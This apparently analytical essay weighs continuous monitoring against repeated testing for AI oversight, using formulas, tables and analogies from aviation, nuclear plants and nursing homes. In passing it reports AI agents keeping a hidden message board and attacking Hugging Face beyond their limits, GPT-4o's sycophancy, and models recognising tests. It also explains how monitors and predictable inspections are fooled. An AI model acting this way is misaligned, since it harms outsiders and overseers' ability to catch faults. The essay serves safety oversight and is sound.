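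Protected reporting of near misses is one answer, and aviation has used it since the 1970s. American pilots can report an unsafe event in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate them, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Under a similar scheme for AI, OpenAI could have reported the agents' message board in May without fear of a penalty, and other developers could have checked their own servers for something similar. The scheme would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because it harmed a third party.

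Protection could shelter a company that keeps reporting the same fault without repairing it. The scheme could limit this by covering a given weakness only once, or only while the company keeps to a schedule for fixing it. It could also be harder to hide who sent a report than it is for NASA, which receives reports from thousands of people at many airlines. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so experts might recognise a company from a description of its systems.

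Individual employees need protection too. Illinois forbids retaliation against staff responsible for managing critical safety risks when they tell the state, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a serious danger. Outside evaluators are not on that list, so an employee who tells an embedded METR researcher about an ignored alert would have to rely on other laws or a contract for protection. Adding evaluators and the annual auditor would be a small change, and it would help reduce the fear of talking to outsiders that followed the dismissals at OpenAI.

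Brundage and colleagues propose a related protection, "safe harbors" for outside auditors and safety researchers who act in good faith and follow established practice. They also want a public-interest body that oversees auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, and standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Illinois requires auditors to be competent and financially independent but lets the developer choose its auditor every year, so it would benefit from both the oversight body and the standard terms before the first audits begin in 2028.

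## When continuous evidence gives more confidence than repeated tests

Reporting laws can make companies disclose evidence, but an official with a limited budget still has to decide whether to ask for closer monitoring or more tests. The choice depends on how soon each would reveal a fault and whether anyone would act on the result. The main cases differ widely on both.

| Case | Source of evidence | Detection lag | Recall | Independence of the observer | Power to act |
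|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's injury crashes | Crash reports and mileage | Not published, probably short | Probably high for crashes, nil for events without contact | Waymo compiles the data; insurers' researchers have made their own analysis | Waymo and the federal regulator |
| Waymo's school bus violations | School districts' records | Not published | Unknown | High | Waymo and the regulator; the district could only ask |
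| GPT-4o's sycophancy | Users' reactions | About 3 days | Unknown | Users were independent, but OpenAI interpreted their reactions | OpenAI |
| Claude's server faults, 2025 | Complaints, then an internal investigation | At most 30 days for the routing error | Unknown, very low at first | Users were independent, but only Anthropic could diagnose the faults | Anthropic |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Security alerts and the victim's investigation | 9 days for OpenAI, at most 3 for Hugging Face | Unknown | Hugging Face was independent; METR and Redwood came later, by invitation | Only OpenAI could stop the agents |
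| Anthropic's search of old transcripts | Stored logs | 3 to 8 months where known | Unknown; the first search missed one of four known incidents | Low at first, higher once METR reviewed the incidents | Anthropic |

Nobody has published a recall figure for any of these cases. In all the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, only the developer could correct the fault, so an independent observer could do little more than report it.

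### How long a fault goes undetected

A simple model shows when monitoring finds a fault sooner than testing. Suppose an evaluator tests a system every T months, and each test has a chance s of detecting a certain fault, independently of the other tests. A fault that arises at a random moment waits T/2 on average for the next test. The evaluator needs 1/s tests on average to find it, which adds 1/s − 1 further intervals. The average wait is therefore

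T/2 + T(1/s − 1) = T(1/s − 1/2)

With monitoring, the wait depends on how often the fault shows itself. If it causes m bad events a month, the monitor has recall r, and staff take d months to review an alert, the average wait is

1/(r × m) + d

The table compares quarterly tests that detect the fault 80 per cent of the time with a monitor that has 20 per cent recall and a review time of about a week (0.25 months).

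| Bad events per month | Wait with tests, months | Wait with monitoring, months | Bad events before discovery, tests | Bad events before discovery, monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 22.5 | 7.5 |
| 2.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 5.25 | 2.3 | 5.3 |
| 0.1 | 2.25 | 50.25 | 0.2 | 5.0 |

Even this poor monitor finds a fault sooner than the tests do if the fault causes more than 2.5 bad events a month. In a popular product, even a rare fault can exceed that rate. If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a month and a fault affects one in a million, the fault causes 100 bad events a month. A monitor that detects one in a hundred of those events would find the fault in about five weeks.

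The formulas also help explain some of the cases. For GPT-4o's sycophancy, s was close to zero because no release test measured it, but m was so large that users noticed within days. For the Claude server faults of 2025, m was also large, but recall per event was tiny because the first complaints looked like the usual ones. The review time d lasts until someone who can act understands the alert, so for the fault behind OpenAI's alert of June 2026, d had still not ended after the responders let the run continue.

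### Failures too rare to monitor

Even a monitor with perfect recall is slow to find very rare failures, because it can detect a failure only after it happens. At 0.1 events a month, the first detection would take about ten months. If a single event could kill people, an alert after the event is too late, even if it arrives within a second.

In a deliberate test, evaluators create the dangerous situation instead of waiting for it to occur. Nuclear plants do this with their backup diesel generators, which stand idle unless the plant loses outside power. On 7 October 2024, a generator at the Waterford plant in Louisiana failed during a 24-hour test. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) report *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) gives an exposure time of 94 days, the period for which analysts treat the equipment as degraded. During that period, the plant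 could run normally without its operating record revealing the fault. Without the test, the operators might have discovered it only in an emergency.

Many AI safeguards, such as shutdown mechanisms and filters against weapons requests, may rarely face a serious challenge, so months without a recorded failure are weak evidence that they work. Charnock and colleagues say one of the main benefits of embedded assessment is finding weaknesses before they cause incidents. METR found weaknesses this way when it spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring.

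Deliberate tests still cover only the situations that someone thinks to create or sample. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes an upper limit on the probability of kinds of failure that testers have not yet seen. Once testers find a new kind of failure, it counts as known, and the probability of the remaining unseen kinds falls. Testers can update the limit as results arrive. Like the zero-failure bound, this limit is only as relevant as the mix of situations it is based on, and an attacker may look for situations that no sample contains.

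### Tests that miss the same faults

Repeating tests helps only if they can miss different faults. Three tests that each miss 20 per cent of faults will together miss 0.8 per cent (0.2³) if their misses are independent, but still 20 per cent if they all miss the same faults.

Partial overlap is nearly as bad. Let b be the share of faults that none of the tests can detect, and q the chance that a test misses any other fault. Together, k tests miss a share of

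b + (1 − b) × q^k

If half of the original 20 per cent lies in a shared blind spot, b is 10 per cent and q is about 11 per cent. Two tests then miss 11.1 per cent of faults and three miss 10.1 per cent. More tests cannot reduce this below 10 per cent, so an average detection time would be meaningless without the share of faults that testers never find.

Software engineers met this problem when programs written separately failed on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had students at two universities write 27 programs from the same specification without discussing the work. In 1984 they ran each program on a million random cases. Twenty-three of the programs were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and six of those never failed. Yet eight programs failed together on some cases. If the failures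 had been independent, the chance of that happening even once in the million cases would have been less than one in a billion. The students had named similar parts of the task as the most difficult, which may explain why their mistakes coincided.

Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence where failures must be extremely rare. An engineer who multiplies the small failure rates of several safeguards therefore relies on an assumption that testing cannot check.

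Developers now often use AI models to judge other models' answers, and these judges share mistakes too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were related and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula converts the average correlation φ between the judges' errors into a number of independent votes:

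effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9 per cent of the time.

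Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and several of the models were old by 2026, so the exact figure may not apply to a safety monitor. But a different task, choosing the better of two answers, also gave about two effective votes.

Using judges from different companies may not solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated among models from the same developer, and also among more accurate models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found judges from different providers about as correlated as judges from the same one. The two papers used different datasets and measures, so both results may be right. A developer should measure how much two models' errors overlap before counting the second as an independent check.

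A different kind of source is often more useful than another judge. The agents' message board was one such source when METR checked its transcripts at OpenAI. METR also used GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts that partly came from the same model, which risked a shared blind spot.

### False alarms from constant checking

People who check a system every day will sometimes see a bad day that means nothing. If a daily check has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is

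1 − 0.95^30 = 0.79

An engineer could require stronger evidence before each daily check raises an alarm. If each check has a 0.17 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a month stays below 5 per cent. But the engineer must then fix the number of checks in advance, and the checks will miss more real faults.

When AI judges grade a live product, it is common to check for changes after every result. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested a standard version of this check, which repeats an ordinary significance test on the most recent results each time a new one arrives. The check raised a false alarm in 75 per cent of the data streams where nothing had changed.

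Sequential tests avoid this problem by limiting the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm, which is how *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) defines a valid monitor. One method works like a bet against the developer's claim. In the form given by *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026), a provider promises an average score of at least s₀. The tester starts with an imaginary balance of 1 and multiplies it after each result by

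1 + λ(s₀ − s)

where s is the latest score and λ is the size of the bet. The tester must choose λ before seeing the score, and keep it small enough that the balance cannot become negative. Low scores make the balance grow and high scores make it shrink. If the provider keeps its promise, the balance cannot grow on average.

To limit false alarms to 5 per cent, the tester raises the alarm when the balance reaches 1/0.05, or 20. If the balance reached 20 more than 5 per cent of the time for a system that kept its promise, a gambler who stopped playing at 20 would finish with more than 1 on average, which is impossible in a game with no advantage. The 5 per cent limit therefore holds however often the tester checks the balance. This is a case of Ville's inequality, which *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) states in general form.

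Suppose a provider promises that 98 per cent of answers will be correct. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0. With λ = 1, each correct answer multiplies the balance by 0.98 and each wrong one by 1.98. The tester checks 100 random answers a day.

| Day | Wrong answers | Balance at the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 5 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 6 | 23.8 |

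On the fourth day, the balance passes 20 and the tester raises the alarm. If the true error rate is 4 per cent, reaching 20 takes roughly 380 answers on average. Detecting a rise to only 2.5 per cent requires smaller bets and about 5,000 answers.

The method is slow to detect a system that starts well and deteriorates later. A month of 3,000 answers with a 1 per cent error rate would shrink the balance almost to zero. If the error rate then rose to 4 per cent, the tester would need about 5,400 more answers, or nearly eight weeks, to bring the balance back up to 20. Starting a new balance every month solves this, but creates twelve chances of a false alarm a year. Raising the threshold from 20 to 240 keeps the total chance of a false alarm over the year at 5 per cent, but detection within a month then takes about 690 answers instead of 380.

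An alarm may also mean that the judge has changed and the product has not. To check, Li has the current judge regularly re-score a fixed set of human-labelled items, so any shift in those scores must come from the judge. When Li silently replaced one Gemini model with another as judge, the method detected the change in all 60 runs. When Li gave the judge stricter instructions, which also disturbed the product's scores, the method correctly attributed the shift to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. By design, it attributes the shift to the judge whenever the product's scores and the fixed set's scores trigger alarms close together, so staff could at first dismiss a real decline that happened at the same time.

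Li also found that a mild decline confined to one topic never triggered an alarm in a test of the overall average, although separate tests for each topic could detect it. Running more tests raises the chance of a false alarm, so each test needs a higher threshold.

### Whether to announce an inspection

Even an unannounced inspection can be predictable. American nursing homes are inspected roughly once a year, so they can guess when the next inspection is due. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* finds that homes relax after an inspection and work harder as the next approaches. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, deaths are most frequent when an inspection is least likely.

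Chen and Dillender, in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, also find that nursing homes respond to inspections by adding staff, admitting fewer patients and temporarily discharging more. Having fewer patients makes the remaining work easier, so an inspector who saw only the week of the inspection would overestimate the usual standard of care. An AI developer could similarly put extra people on alert reviews during an evaluator's visit, or postpone its riskiest experiments.

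Air pollution shows the same pattern on a shorter cycle. Some American monitors measure the air only once every six days, on a published schedule. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to show that the air was significantly worse on unmonitored days. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped time the reductions.

The US Environmental Protection Agency's watchdog likewise warned of underreported pollution (EPA Office of Inspector General, 2025). According to Oil and Gas Watch, the watchdog's analysis found that soot was about 9 per cent higher when monitors that run every third day were off. But soot also rose by about 4 per cent when daily monitors went down, so the schedule may not explain the whole difference. The watchdog did not accuse any particular site of cheating.

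If nobody is hiding anything, regular visits find faults sooner than random ones because they leave no long gaps. With the same average of one visit every three months and the same 80 per cent chance of detection, the average waits are as follows.

| Timing of visits | Average wait for a fault nobody hides | Can the company predict the next visit? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date every quarter | 2.25 months | Yes |
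| One random day in each quarter | 2.45 months | Partly; after an early visit it can relax until the next quarter |
| Completely random | 3.75 months | No |

Visiting on one random day in each quarter adds only about six days of delay. An occasional second visit in the same quarter would remove the period after the first when a company knows it won't be visited. If a company can hide a fault whenever it expects a visit, visits on fixed dates may never reveal the fault, and any of the random schedules is better.

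The benefit of surprise may still be modest. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* estimates that making visits unpredictable would increase nursing homes' effort as much as inspecting them 10 per cent more often. That estimate comes from a model of how homes respond, not from a trial. Surprise should also matter most for things a company can change within days, such as staffing, and less for things it can't change in time for a visit, such as its training methods.

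An evaluator with standing access to logs can get much of the benefit of an unannounced visit by choosing past days at random and checking how staff handled the alerts. The company cannot change how it responded to a past alert, although it could alter the record if the logs are not secure. An unannounced test of the model itself has to look like ordinary use, such as a replay of recorded conversations.

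### Whether small incidents predict large ones

Monitoring could help with rare disasters if common, minor incidents gave warning of them. Herbert Heinrich, an American safety pioneer, proposed in the 1930s that behind every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. Later writers drew this as a triangle. Many managers concluded that preventing small accidents would also prevent deaths.

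The evidence for Heinrich's safety triangle is mixed. Yorio and Moore studied more than 25,000 workplaces over 13 years in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (2018). The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, where they worked, called the triangle useful but complicated in *The "safety triangle"* (2018). *Heinrich Revisited* (2020) found that less severe incidents at a mine can predict deaths there in a later year, though with significant caveats.

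But CSRA, a construction safety research group at the University of Colorado, analysed 17 years of data and found no discernible link between the recordable injury rate and deaths. It concluded that recordable injuries are almost entirely random. A company with five injuries in a year could easily have a true average anywhere between 1.6 and 11.7 injuries a year, so a change in its yearly rate is often no evidence that its safety has changed.

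The cause of an incident may matter more than its severity. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* quotes a former safety director at General Motors who noticed in the late 1980s that the hazards killing workers had nothing to do with sprains and strains. His managers still believed that reducing minor injuries would eliminate deaths. Similarly, a drop in a chatbot's rude answers would be weak evidence of whether its agents might break out of a test environment.

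The NRC rates events by risk instead of simply counting them. Its *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* explains how analysts calculate the probability that each event would have led to reactor core damage, given what had already failed. If equipment was out of order but nothing else happened, they calculate how much this raised the probability of core damage. An event generally counts as a "precursor" at one in a million, an "important" one at one in 10,000 and a "significant" one at one in 1,000.

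In 2024 the programme reviewed 165 event reports. Analysts selected 24 as potential precursors, and nine qualified. The year's tenth precursor involved the generator at Waterford, which was the subject of an inspection finding but no event report. Inspections and event reports therefore complemented each other.

Hunter's figures for 2015 to 2024 show why counting precursors can mislead. Two of the 74 precursors, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65 per cent of the total risk. On average, each of those two carried about 67 times as much risk as each of the others. Preventing half of the other 72 would have reduced the total risk by only about 18 per cent on average.

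Hunter takes the absence of rising trends as a sign that oversight remains effective. That may be right, but two important events in ten years are too few to reveal a moderate change in their frequency. Even if the true rate stayed at two per decade, chance would produce four or more in about one decade in seven. No American reactor suffered core damage in those years, so the calculated risks come from engineering models, not observed accidents.

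An AI developer could use the same reasoning to rank near misses. Suppose an agent escapes its closed environment and only two safeguards remain: a network filter that fails 10 per cent of the time and a human response that comes too late 50 per cent of the time. If the safeguards fail independently, the incident has a 5 per cent chance of becoming an attack on an outsider. If the agent has stolen a password that lets it disable both, the chance is close to 100 per cent.

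Nuclear engineers have detailed models of each plant, but AI developers do not yet have good estimates of such probabilities. Even a rough ranking would help staff decide what to investigate. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, a count of incidents at OpenAI would have included only a few minor ones in which nobody was hurt. But an analyst who asked which safeguards remained after agents took over an internal server would have had a reason to stop the runs. This is a single case, so it cannot show how often similar warnings are not followed by a serious incident.

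### Conditions for relying on continuous evidence

The case for continuous evidence over further tests is strongest when all of the following conditions hold. Each has already made a difference in practice or in an experiment.

| Condition | Where it held | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| The failure occurs often enough in use | Waymo's injury crashes | Deaths, for which 271.3 million miles are too few |
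| Someone has measured what the evidence misses | METR traced board messages to estimate how much of the agents' activity its transcripts covered | Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts with unknown recall |
| The sources have different blind spots | Austin's school district recorded violations that Waymo's crash data left out | A Claude Code bug in 2026 got past code reviews, software tests and staff use |
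| The evidence covers the product people use | Anthropic posted a notice of failed Claude requests within six minutes in June 2026 | Checks on Claude's underlying service could not find faults in Claude Code |
| Frequent checks do not produce frequent false alarms | Li's sequential test, which limits the chance of ever raising one | The ordinary rolling test, which raised one in 75 per cent of unchanged streams |
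| Neither the company nor the model can prepare for the check | GPT-5.2 classified replayed conversations as tests about as rarely as real ones | GPT-5.2 recognised at least 98.9 per cent of conventional tests |
| The company does not choose what the observer sees | The Austin school district kept its own records | OpenAI selected the transcripts for METR's first visit |
| Someone able to act receives the evidence and does so | OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o within days | OpenAI let its agents' run continue after the alert of June 2026 |

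A developer can fix most of these failures. Claims about catastrophic failures will still need deliberate tests of the safeguards, because a developer cannot safely make such failures more frequent to gather evidence.
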